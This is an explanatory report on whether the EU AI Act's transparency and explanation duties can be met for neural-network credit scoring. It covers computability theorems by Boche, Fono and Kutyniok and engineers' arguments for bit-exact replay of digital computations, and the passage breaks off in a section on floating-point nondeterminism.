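# Can numerical computation meet the EU AI Act's transparency duties? Tracing the factors behind a model's output

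## What the AI Act requires and what tracing a computation can mean

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Apart from outright bans, its most demanding rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which are either used for one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as credit scoring, or serve as safety parts of products that EU law already regulates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives the example of a credit score that prevents someone from getting a loan. It also gives, as one reason for the law, that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision.

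Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network. The network puts one applicant's risk of default at 70 percent, and the bank refuses the loan. The factors behind the refusal could include an input, such as the applicant's existing debt; a weight, which is one of the adjustable numbers inside the network; a training example, such as a loan from years ago that went bad and that the network learned from; and a numerical accident, such as the computer rounding an intermediate result up rather than down. Mathematicians, engineers and lawyers disagree on whether anyone can reliably determine which factors produced such a refusal, and on whether the law requires anyone to do so.

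### How a neural network reaches a score

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then passes z through an activation function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Without a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, several layers could compute no more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

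A toy network for the refused loan could have three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1: income (0.4 for this applicant), existing debt (0.9) and years at the current address (0.2). One unit in the middle layer computes 2 × debt − income − 0.5, which is 0.9, and ReLU leaves that unchanged. A second unit computes income + years − 0.8, which is −0.2, and ReLU turns that into 0. The output unit multiplies the first result by 1.5, then subtracts twice the second result and 0.5, which gives 0.85. Finally, the function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts 0.85 into a probability of 0.70, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5.

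Even in a network this small, it is hard to say which input decided the refusal. Raising the years at the address from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the risk unchanged, since the second unit stays at 0. Raising them to 0.9 lowers the risk to 0.46, so the applicant gets the loan. Cutting the debt from 0.9 to 0.6 would also get the applicant the loan, with a risk of 0.49. Whether the short time at the address contributed to the refusal therefore depends on whether we consider small changes, which have no effect, or large ones. Working networks have anywhere from thousands to many billions of weights, and nobody can tell what role an input plays by looking at them.

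Nobody picks the weights by hand either. Developers usually start from random values and feed in past loans whose outcome they know. They measure the network's error with a loss function L, and then shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size, and the derivative is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. The developers repeat this update many times over the examples. Each past loan influences a great many weights, and no weight depends on just one loan. After training, the computer scores a new applicant by running the arithmetic with the weights held fixed. It uses a limited number of digits, so it rounds at almost every step.

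### The duties in the Act

The Act divides its duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The deployer uses the system in their professional activity. In the loan case, a software firm may be the provider and the bank the deployer. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the system requirements in Articles 11 to 14, while the duty in Article 86 falls on the deployer.

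Article 13 contains the central transparency duty. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must make a high-risk system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The same paragraph requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", judged by whether provider and deployer can meet their other obligations. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could lower it, and the hardware the system needs. Two other required items, both qualified by "where applicable", bear directly on explanation: any technical capability the system has for supplying information relevant to explaining its output, and information that lets deployers interpret that output.

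Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

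Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is "a level of traceability" of the system's functioning that suits its intended use. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These include the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 sets no such minimum for credit scoring, so it does not expressly require anyone to log the applicant's inputs or the version of the weights.

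Much of that detail belongs instead in the technical documentation. Under Article 11 the provider must draw it up before the system goes on the market and keep it current. Its readers, as the European Commission's *Article 11* page makes clear, are national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that check whether products conform to EU law. The refused applicant is not among them. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out the contents, and they go a good way into the machinery:

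- the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the goal that its optimisation pursues, and how much the various parameters matter;
- the versions of the relevant software and firmware, and the hardware on which the system is meant to run;
- the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data, with the methods of labelling and cleaning;
- an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need in order to interpret outputs;
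- dated and signed test reports.

Smaller firms may supply all this in simplified form.

Recital 27 gives background to these articles. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 27 lists seven non-binding ethical principles that an expert group appointed by the Commission drew up in 2019. One of them is transparency, which the artificialintelligenceact.eu page *Recital 27* defines as developing and using AI in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability", making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and informing deployers of its capabilities and limits and affected persons of their rights. Article 12 also uses the word "traceability", but "explainability" does not appear in Articles 11 to 14 or Article 86.

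Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. That person may demand from the deployer, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 86* page, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, except for critical infrastructure. EU or national law can lawfully restrict the right, and it applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right.

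Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, also sets transparency duties. The European Commission lists these as telling people when they are dealing with AI and labelling what AI generates, not tracing how an output came about. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, published in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026 according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), also cover disclosure and labelling rather than tracing.

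### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 11 to 14. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that are to supervise the rules. The amendment changed one subparagraph of Article 11, on the simplified form for smaller firms, and left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14 and 86 unchanged.

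If a provider has lawfully placed a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. A bank could therefore keep using an unaltered scoring model from 2027 without meeting Article 13. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The recital explaining the design-change rule does not specify whether retraining a network on newer loans counts as a change of design, which matters for models that firms retrain every few months.

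The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, outside the sections it delayed. The article therefore still applies from the Act's general starting date, which the *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives as 2 August 2026. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), notes that the amendment left the general date unchanged.

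It is still doubtful that the refused applicant can use the right today. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The provision on older systems also suggests that the applicant cannot use the right yet, because it exempts "operators", which include deployers, from the whole Act and not only from Chapter III. On a plain reading, the right is formally in force in 2026, but someone refused a loan that year has no system to exercise it against. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not settle the question, since it has no entry for Article 86. In the meantime, the applicant can turn to data-protection law, under which courts have already ruled on explanations of automated decisions.

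### Four meanings of tracing, and five positions

People who argue about tracing a computation often have different things in mind, and the refused loan shows how far these lie apart.

Tracing a computation can mean replaying it. The bank keeps the applicant's inputs, the weights and the software settings, runs the same computation again, and gets the identical 0.70. An auditor can then confirm that the score on file is the one the system gave. Replay does not show whether debt or address mattered more to the score.

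Tracing a computation can also mean showing that nothing outside the specified problem affected the result. This requires a ground-truth function, a mathematical rule that gives the correct output for every input. Such a rule is easier to write down for an equation than for a loan. Given the rule, one can ask whether the result was also affected by rounding, the order in which the machine added its terms, or the way it stored a number. These effects hardly matter for an applicant at 0.70, but rounding could change the decision for one whose exact score is very close to the cut-off. A replay would not reveal the problem, because it would repeat the same rounding. Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok propose a definition of transparency in this sense, under which the result may depend only on the input's value, never on how the machine encodes that value.

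Tracing can also mean dividing the output among its sources. The share assigned to an input, an internal part or a training example is called an attribution. Dividing the output among the internal parts of the toy network is easy, because the first middle unit adds 1.35 to the final sum, the second adds nothing and the constant subtracts 0.5. The division among inputs depends on the baseline, which is the reference input against which we measure change. The short stay accounts for 24 percentage points of risk compared with an otherwise identical applicant whose address scores 0.9, but for none compared with one whose address scores 0.3. Dividing the output among past loans is harder still, because it requires knowing what the weights would have been if a given loan had been left out of the training data.

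Last, tracing can mean giving a person the main reasons. "Your existing debt is high for your income" leaves out nearly all the arithmetic but may still be what the applicant needs to contest the refusal or try again later. The reasons for the bank's decision can also include things outside the network, such as the cut-off at 0.5 or a loan officer's choice not to override the score. An explanation like this can sound right but be wrong about what the model did. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches the model's actual working.

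The five positions in the dispute rely on different meanings of tracing a computation, which is partly why some of them are compatible. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok argue that transparency depends on retracing the factors that influence a computation, and that for some problems digital computers cannot guarantee this. Engineers reply that a digital run consists of finitely many definite operations on stored bits, so anyone who has kept the inputs, weights and settings can replay it. Attribution researchers hold that one can estimate the deciding factors from the network itself. Others would keep opaque networks out of decisions like this one and have the bank use a model simple enough for a person to read. Lawyers answer that the Act requires an explanation its recipient can use, not a complete trace.

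## The case that digital computers cannot guarantee transparency

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok claim that for some problems, no program on any digital computer can guarantee transparency, however fast the machine or careful the programmer. This is the most far-reaching claim in the dispute. Boche is an information theorist at the Technical University of Munich, and Fono and Kutyniok are mathematicians at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Their argument starts with an everyday idea of what people affected by a decision should be able to see and ends with theorems about what computers can calculate.

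### From visible factors to a minimum condition

*Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2025) discusses three demands on automated decisions. Algorithmic transparency means that lawmakers, operators, users and other affected people can see the factors that determine a result. Algorithmic accountability means determining who is responsible for the harm from a faulty decision. A right to explanation entitles the affected person to know all the relevant factors and how they applied in the particular case. These definitions are not the Act's own wording. The paper treats transparency as the foundation of the other two demands, because nobody can assign responsibility for a decision without understanding how it was made, and because an explanation is transparency applied to a single case.

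Checking that all the factors behind a result are visible requires a list of the factors that belong there. Boche and colleagues take this list from the mathematical description of the problem, in which only the inputs of the ground-truth function f are allowed to influence the answer. If the bank defines its score as a fixed formula in income, debt and years at the address, the legitimate factors are those three numbers and the constants in the formula. The time of day and the make of the server are not legitimate factors.

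A digital computer has to encode the numbers in the formula, and the encoding adds something the formula does not contain. Most real numbers do not fit into a finite string of digits. A computer can handle π only through a program that produces as many digits as the task needs, and many different programs do this equally well. They all describe the same number, so the choice between them should not affect the result. If it does, the result depends on something outside the problem. Suppose an applicant's debt is exactly one third of her income, and one of the bank's servers stores this ratio as 0.333 while another stores it as 0.334. If the first server approves the loan and the second refuses it, an explanation in terms of income and debt leaves out the encoding, which decided the case.

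For this reason the three call a transparent implementation a minimum requirement. Even when the encoding has no influence on the score, it may still be unknown how much the debt contributed, but anyone who wants to measure that contribution must first know that the score came only from the inputs. The argument assumes a computer with unlimited time and memory that can read its inputs to any number of digits, so better hardware or more careful rounding cannot repair the failures it identifies.

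### Representations, Turing machines and computable functions

Under Definition 2.3 of the 2025 paper, which applies to any kind of computer, an implementation is transparent in a computing model if carrying out the algorithm in that model does not alter the function that the algorithm realises. The standard model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite list of rules without error. Computer scientists widely accept that a Turing machine can carry out anything a digital computer can, so if no Turing machine can do a task, no digital computer can do it either.

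A Turing machine receives a real number x as a representation, a sequence of fractions r₁, r₂, r₃, … that closes in on x at a known rate:

|rₖ − x| ≤ 2⁻ᵏ for every k

The first term may be off by up to a half, the second by up to a quarter, and the tenth by up to 1/1024. For example, 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on represents 1/3, as does 0.4, 0.34, 0.334 and so on. The theory covers only numbers for which some program can produce such a sequence. These include all fractions, π and the square root of 2, but not all real numbers, since there are more real numbers than programs.

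An implementation on a digital computer is transparent in the Turing model (Definition 2.9) if the machine's outputs encode the same result for any two representations of the same input x.

Definition 2.11 covers correctness. A function f is Borel-Turing computable, or computable for short, if a single machine turns every representation of every input x into a representation of f(x). In practice, the user sets an error tolerance, the machine determines how precise the input must be, and it returns an answer guaranteed to be within that tolerance.

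In the loan example, one unit of the toy network computes 2 × debt − income − 0.5. To produce the k-th term of its output, a machine can read term k + 2 of the debt and term k + 2 of the income and do the arithmetic on those fractions. The debt contributes an error of at most 2 × 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ and the income at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾. The total is at most three quarters of 2⁻ᵏ, which is within the limit. This works for any representation of the two inputs. ReLU does not increase the error, because shifting z by some amount never shifts max(z, 0) by more. A whole trained network is a chain of such steps, so its output is also computable, and the difficulties must have another source.

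The central result, Theorem 2.19, is that an algorithm that realises f and has a transparent implementation in the Turing model exists exactly when f is computable. Suppose an implementation is not transparent. Then some input x has two representations for which the machine's outputs encode different results. At most one of those results can equal f(x), so the machine does not realise f. Every correct implementation is therefore transparent, and if one exists, f is computable, since "computable" means that some machine returns f(x) for every representation of x. Conversely, if f is computable, such a machine exists, and its result cannot vary with the encoding.

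The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. Transparency in this sense is easy to achieve on its own: a machine that refuses every applicant satisfies Definition 2.9, since no encoding can change its answer. Boche and colleagues therefore also require the algorithm to solve the problem. For a function that is not computable, no algorithm can meet both requirements. Every program has some input, in some encoding, for which its output settles on a wrong number or never settles.

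### A threshold defeats every machine

A very simple function already has this defect:

f(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0, and f(x) = 0 if x < 0

The bank's cut-off has the same form. Let x be 0.5 minus the applicant's exact risk. Then 1 means the bank grants the loan, and 0 means it refuses.

Suppose a machine reads the representation −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on, in which the k-th term is −2⁻ᵏ. Each term is as far from 0 as the rules allow, so this is a valid representation of x = 0, and the correct answer is 1. The machine must answer after reading finitely many terms, so suppose it correctly answers 1 after ten, the last of which is −1/1024.

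Now consider the input x = −1/2048. One of its representations begins with the same ten terms. The k-th of them differs from −1/2048 by 2⁻ᵏ − 1/2048, which is less than the permitted 2⁻ᵏ, and from the eleventh term on the sequence can repeat −1/2048. The machine has received the same ten fractions as before, so it again outputs 1. The correct answer is 0, because −1/2048 is negative.

Reading more terms does not help. If the machine answers after a hundred terms, it fails in the same way on the input −2⁻¹⁰¹. If it keeps reading until the terms determine the answer, it never answers for x = 0, because no finite number of terms rules out a slightly negative input.

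A programmer can force a decision, for instance by having the machine read ten terms and answer according to the sign of the tenth. This program always stops. But for x = 0 it answers 0 when it receives −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on, and 1 when it receives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The applicant and her risk are the same in both cases, so the encoding determines whether she gets the loan. Definition 2.9 forbids this kind of outside factor.

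Every computable function on the real numbers is continuous, so a function that jumps, such as the threshold, cannot be computable. Relatedly, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, recall that no algorithm can decide for every pair of computable real numbers whether the two are equal. If they differ, a machine will eventually determine which is larger. But the comparison always finishes for two fractions given exactly.

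The problem a threshold causes is confined to inputs at or near it. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, with the smooth function (2/π) · arctan(x). This function is computable and lies within 0.1 of the correct value wherever x is more than about 6.3 away from zero. With 1000x in place of x, the same accuracy holds everywhere outside a strip of about 0.0063 on either side of zero. A larger multiplier makes the strip thinner, but none removes it, because no computable function stays within a fixed error smaller than 1 of the sign function everywhere. A program that computes an applicant's risk to increasing precision can eventually classify anyone whose risk is not exactly 0.5, but it can never establish that a risk is exactly 0.5.

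Having the machine refer borderline cases to a loan officer does not remove the difficulty, because adding a third answer, "unsure", creates sharp borders between "unsure" and each of the other two answers. Boche and colleagues link this remedy to a question raised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel about whether a machine can know when it does not know. More generally, for functions whose inputs form one connected range, a program can correctly report whether an approximation is within a given tolerance for every input only if some other program could meet that tolerance everywhere, which would make the warning unnecessary. A weaker check is still possible. For the sign function, a program can confirm every case in which the approximation is accurate enough, but it may run forever on the others.

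### Reconstructing an image from too few measurements

A critic could dismiss the threshold as a puzzle about a single point. The main application in the 2025 paper is harder to dismiss, because it comes from medical imaging. A magnetic resonance or computed tomography scanner does not photograph the body. It takes measurements from which a computer has to work out the picture:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the unknown image, written as a list of N values, and y is the list of m measurements. The matrix A describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements, and e is noise. Scanning costs time and money, so m is usually smaller than N. With fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many images fit the data equally well, and one needs a rule for choosing among them. The theorem covers two widely used rules:

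Basis pursuit: minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε

Square-root lasso: minimise λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂

The expression ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x, and making it small tends to produce images with few non-zero entries. The length of the mismatch between the image and the measurements, in the ordinary sense, is ‖Ax − y‖₂. Basis pursuit allows a mismatch of up to ε, while the lasso uses λ to set the balance between simplicity and fit. The ground truth here is fully explicit, since the rule fixes which images count as correct for given A and y.

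Theorem 4.5 of the 2025 paper applies to any N of at least 2 and any m smaller than N, with either ε fixed strictly between 0 and 1/4 or λ fixed at a fraction strictly between 0 and 5/4. It states that no single Turing machine solves the problem for every matrix of that size and every list of measurements, even if the machine may return any one of several equally good images. By Theorem 2.19, no transparent algorithm for the task exists either.

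The smallest case has two unknowns and one measurement, y = 1. Let ε be 0.1 and let the matrix be A = (1 + 2⁻ⁿ, 1). Basis pursuit then looks for the cheapest pair of values with (1 + 2⁻ⁿ)x₁ + x₂ equal to at least 0.9. Each unit of x₁ counts for slightly more than a unit of x₂, so the cheapest solution puts everything into the first value:

x = (0.9/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ), 0)

Swapping the two entries of the matrix puts everything into the second value instead. For n = 20 the two matrices differ by about one part in a million, yet the original gives an image of roughly (0.9, 0), with only the first pixel bright, and the swapped one gives roughly (0, 0.9), with only the second bright. At A = (1, 1), exactly between the two matrices, both images are correct, and so is every mixture of them.

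Boche and colleagues turn this jump into a proof by using it to encode the question of whether a program will eventually stop. Turing showed that no algorithm can answer this question for every program. For any given program, they define a matrix that is (1, 1) if the program never stops and (1 + 2⁻q, 1) if it stops after q steps. One can calculate this matrix to any precision without knowing which case holds. One runs the program for j steps, and if it is still running, the first entry lies within 2⁻ʲ of 1.

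Suppose a reconstruction algorithm works for every matrix. For (1, 1) it has to return one particular image, in which at least one of the two pixels has a value of 0.45 or more. Say it is the second; if it is the first, the same argument works with the entries of all the matrices swapped. If the program never stops, the matrix built from it is (1, 1), so the second pixel of the algorithm's output is at least 0.45. If the program stops, that pixel is 0. Calculating the pixel to within 0.1 is enough to tell whether the program stops. The algorithm would therefore decide whether any program stops, which is impossible, so it cannot exist.

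Lowering the required accuracy does not solve the problem. Boche and colleagues proved that no computable function always comes within 1/4 of the basis pursuit solution, or within 1/8 of the lasso solution. Both results hold even when A and y stay within fixed bounds. The small example makes this plausible, since its measurement is always 1 and its matrix entries all lie between 1 and 1.5. The proof needs matrices that are close together, but it does not use large numbers.

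The result also holds for problems that a standard test rates as safe. Engineers use a problem's condition number to measure how strongly a very small change in the problem alters the solution, and a low number normally means that a calculation is safe. Yet for the same range of ε and for λ below 1, there is a set of problems whose condition numbers are all at most 1 on which every computable function is still off by at least 1/10 on at least one of them. This is possible because a condition number describes each problem separately. Changing the matrix (1 + 2⁻ⁿ, 1) by much less than 2⁻ⁿ leaves the brightness in the first pixel and barely affects its value, so this matrix has a low condition number. So does (1, 1), because every matrix near it has a solution close to one of the many solutions at (1, 1). But no program can determine from finitely many digits on which side of (1, 1) a matrix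 lies.

Deep learning does not avoid this limit. A trained network's output is computable, so if a training procedure could produce a suitable network for every matrix, the procedure and the network together would form the algorithm that cannot exist. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen had earlier found similar limits on accuracy, which also apply to algorithms that use random numbers. Boche and colleagues adopted part of their method and extended the result to the weakest definition of computability in common use. The limit depends on the type of machine. In *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) found that an idealised analog machine that stores real numbers exactly can solve such problems, but no such machine exists.

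### Classification

Credit scoring is more like classification than image reconstruction, since the bank sorts applicants into two groups. *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to functions that assign each input to one of several classes.

Their Theorem 3.1 concerns two classes at distance zero, meaning that they have members arbitrarily close to each other. As printed, the theorem rules out a computable classifier for any two such classes, which is slightly too strong. Let one class be all numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and the other all numbers strictly between 1 and 2. The distance between them is zero, but a machine can tell them apart by comparing the input with 1. The comparison always finishes because 1 belongs to neither class and so is never an input.

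The paper's appendix contains a form of the result that does hold. If the possible inputs make up one connected region, such as all combinations of income, debt and years strictly between 0 and 1, then the only computable classifiers are those that put every applicant in the same class. Otherwise, the decision must change somewhere on a straight line between an applicant who gets the loan and one who does not, and the threshold problem arises again at that point. Classes with a gap between them cause no difficulty. If one class covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and the other those from 2 to 3, a machine only needs to check whether the input is above or below 1.5.

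Boche and colleagues expect such gaps to be rare in practice, because most classification tasks arise from a continuous process. An image can change gradually from showing a tumour to not showing one, and an applicant's finances can decline gradually from sound to hopeless. Boche and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee correct performance on common classification problems.

The classification theorem is an objection to sharp cut-offs on continuous quantities in general, so it counts less against neural networks than it may seem to. Boche and colleagues point out that in a typical classifier, a continuous network first computes some numbers, and a separate final step turns them into a class. The failure occurs in that final step. In the toy network, all the arithmetic up to the risk of 0.70 is computable, but the comparison with 0.5 is not. The problem does not become more serious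 as a network grows. A bank that replaced its network with the rule "refuse anyone whose debt exceeds half their income" would have the same problem at the boundary, although everybody could understand the rule.

### Training

A training algorithm may be unable to find a correct network even when one exists. Boche and colleagues consider a network whose layout is known but whose weights are hidden. The learner receives n samples, each consisting of an input and the network's output for it, and must find weights that produce the same function, though not necessarily the original ones.

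Theorem 3.2 shows that no algorithm succeeds for every hidden network. Its conditions exclude very little that engineers use. The network needs at least one middle layer, with at least three units in the first. The activation function must be computable, have limited steepness and not be a straight line. ReLU meets all three requirements. The inputs must come from a bounded region that is not just a scattering of points. Under these conditions, for every number of samples n, every learning algorithm and every margin of error, there is a hidden network for which the algorithm's weights miss every correct set of weights by more than the margin. This remains true even if a teacher picks the n most informative samples. Therefore, no algorithm can recover the exact function for every hidden network either.

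The proof relies on an earlier finding that two networks can compute almost the same function even though one of them needs far larger weights. Three ReLU units are enough to build an example:

g(x) = 300 · ReLU(x) − 600 · ReLU(x − h) + 300 · ReLU(x − 2h), with h = 1/30,000

This function is zero except for a spike between 0 and 2h, where it rises to 0.01 and falls back to zero. Its output is therefore always within 0.01 of that of a network that always returns zero. But the spike has a slope of 300, and the slope of a network with three middle units cannot exceed three times the square of its largest weight, so at least one weight must be 10 or more. A spike of the same height with a slope of 30,000 needs a weight of at least 100, and the required weight grows without limit as the spike gets steeper.

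In simplified form, the argument starts from the fact that the samples all lie in the same small range however steep the spike is, with inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs between 0 and 0.01. A computable learning algorithm is continuous, so for a fixed number of samples from a bounded range, its weights cannot exceed some limit. A sufficiently steep spike requires weights far beyond that limit, so the algorithm cannot find them.

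How much this matters to a bank is debatable, because no hidden network generated its old loans and it does not need to recover a function exactly. Boche and colleagues show that the obstacle disappears if the learner may make small errors. For any tolerance, there is an algorithm that finds a network matching all the training samples within that tolerance, provided again that the samples come from a network of the given layout. If the hidden network's weights also stay below a known limit, the guarantee extends to inputs close to the samples. These algorithms try possible networks one by one, and Boche and colleagues do not consider them practical for training.

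### What the authors conclude for the law, and the limits they state

Boche and colleagues therefore conclude that potential legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation "may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware". Where the ground-truth function is not computable, nobody can certify that a digital system will always return the correct result and that the way numbers are encoded will never affect it. They do not claim that every AI system breaks the law. They suggest that computability could help to check compliance with legal requirements, because before building a system, people could ask whether a guarantee is possible.

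For image reconstruction, the 2025 paper leaves developers with three options. They can narrow the task, since an algorithm may work for a limited class of scanners even though none can work for all matrices. They can hope for computers that go beyond digital processing. Or they can accept that a provable certificate is not available. The first option matters in practice because a hospital only needs an algorithm that works for its own scanners. Boche and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generality and trustworthiness.

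They warn that their conclusions may not carry over to other settings without further support. Image reconstruction is unusually tidy because the matrix A is known and determines what counts as correct, whereas deep learning mostly serves tasks for which nobody can write down such a rule. They still suspect a general pattern, because if digital computers run into limits in such an orderly setting, they are unlikely to avoid them in messier ones. They have not proved this, and each new task would need its own proof.

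The choice of ground truth can also change the answer. Boche and colleagues define trustworthiness as requiring verifiably correct results. They call this notion rather strict and note that others suit practical systems better. They also find that some problem descriptions avoid the impossibility altogether, especially quantization, which replaces the real numbers with a fixed grid of values.

Some decisions do not fit the framework. Boche and colleagues mention cases in which someone has to decide on incomplete or uncertain information, so no answer is clearly right or wrong. Lending is such a case because whether an applicant will repay depends on events that have not happened yet, and no formula based on income, debt and years at the address gives the correct answer for everyone. The bank could declare its own trained network and cut-off to be the ground truth. That would make the function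 explicit, but the theorems would affect only applicants at the cut-off.

Boche and colleagues accept that people may choose to use systems that offer no such guarantee. Human judgement, viewed as an algorithm, probably offers none either, because cognitive biases distort it. Self-driving cars could win acceptance just by causing fewer accidents than human drivers. But Boche and colleagues expect that the cars' lack of trustworthiness would still complicate liability after a crash and might eventually keep them off the road.

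## The case that any digital run can be replayed

A bank's server receives the applicant's debt as a fixed string of bits, usually 32 or 64, rather than as one of the endless sequences of fractions in the theorems of Boche, Fono and Kutyniok. It then carries out a finite list of operations, each of which produces a new string from existing ones. Engineers conclude that every step behind the refused loan can be recovered, because anyone who starts from the same strings and performs the same operations in the same order gets the same 0.70 and the same intermediate values.

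### What the bank has to record

Suppose the bank's scoring network has 50 inputs and two middle layers of 100 units each. It then has 15,301 weights and biases, which fill 61 kilobytes at four bytes each, and the bank needs to save them only once per version. Scoring one applicant produces 402 values: a weighted sum and a ReLU output for each of the 200 middle units, and a sum and a probability at the end. With the inputs, they take up less than 2 kilobytes. The bank could keep all of this for a million applicants in 1.8 gigabytes and would hardly need to replay anything. Storage is no obstacle here, but Article 12 does not expressly require a credit-scoring system to log even the inputs.

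Saving the intermediate numbers of a large language model takes far more space. A bank might use such a model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, to assess the documents in a loan application. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) examined Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion weights and 36 layers. While the model processed 4,000 tokens, the attention block in each layer, which is one half of the layer, produced 71 million intermediate numbers. At two bytes each, the numbers from all 36 attention blocks take up about 5 gigabytes, and the other halves of the layers add more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and the technical summary *DeepSeek V4* gives its layer sizes. Saving one vector of 7,168 numbers from each of its 61 layers would take about 5 gigabytes for a request of 6,000 tokens.

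Cankaya considers it infeasible to store all these values, but a replay can regenerate them. The 6,000 tokens themselves fit into 24 kilobytes. Besides the input, the operator has to record:

- the exact type of processor;
- the weights, in the number format the system used;
- how the operator divided the model among several processors;
- the versions of all software, including custom code;
- how many requests the machine processed together at each step.

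The last item is one whole number per step, and the others rarely change. If the model picks its tokens by random sampling, the operator must also keep the random seed, the starting number the software uses to generate its random draws.

With these conditions fixed, Cankaya's repeated runs of unmodified software gave identical bits, even on separate cards of the same type. Moving to a later release of NVIDIA's CUDA software shifted one model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. Results varied randomly only in certain routines for models with integer weights, where parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

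Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) on an ordinary processor. For the attention block, it reproduced all 71 million numbers exactly. An auditor could therefore check a decision years later without the original hardware, if the record is complete. The program does not yet cover other makers' chips.

### Why identical requests get different outputs

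In everyday use, the same language model often gives different answers to the same request. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the model draws each token at random according to its probability. But the answers also vary at a "temperature" of 0, the setting that makes the model always take the most probable token, and this variation starts with the way computers add numbers.

Double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, keeps about 16 significant digits. In this format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a bank refuses applicants whose risk is above 0.6, an applicant whose risk is the sum of these three numbers would be refused under the first grouping but not the second.

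A computer rounds after every addition, so the rounding error depends on how the numbers are grouped. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

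A GPU splits long sums among many cores that work at the same time. Engineers often blamed varying answers on timing, since the core that finishes first might add its share first. Thinking Machines Lab found that timing hardly ever affects the order of addition when a language model generates text, and that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits.

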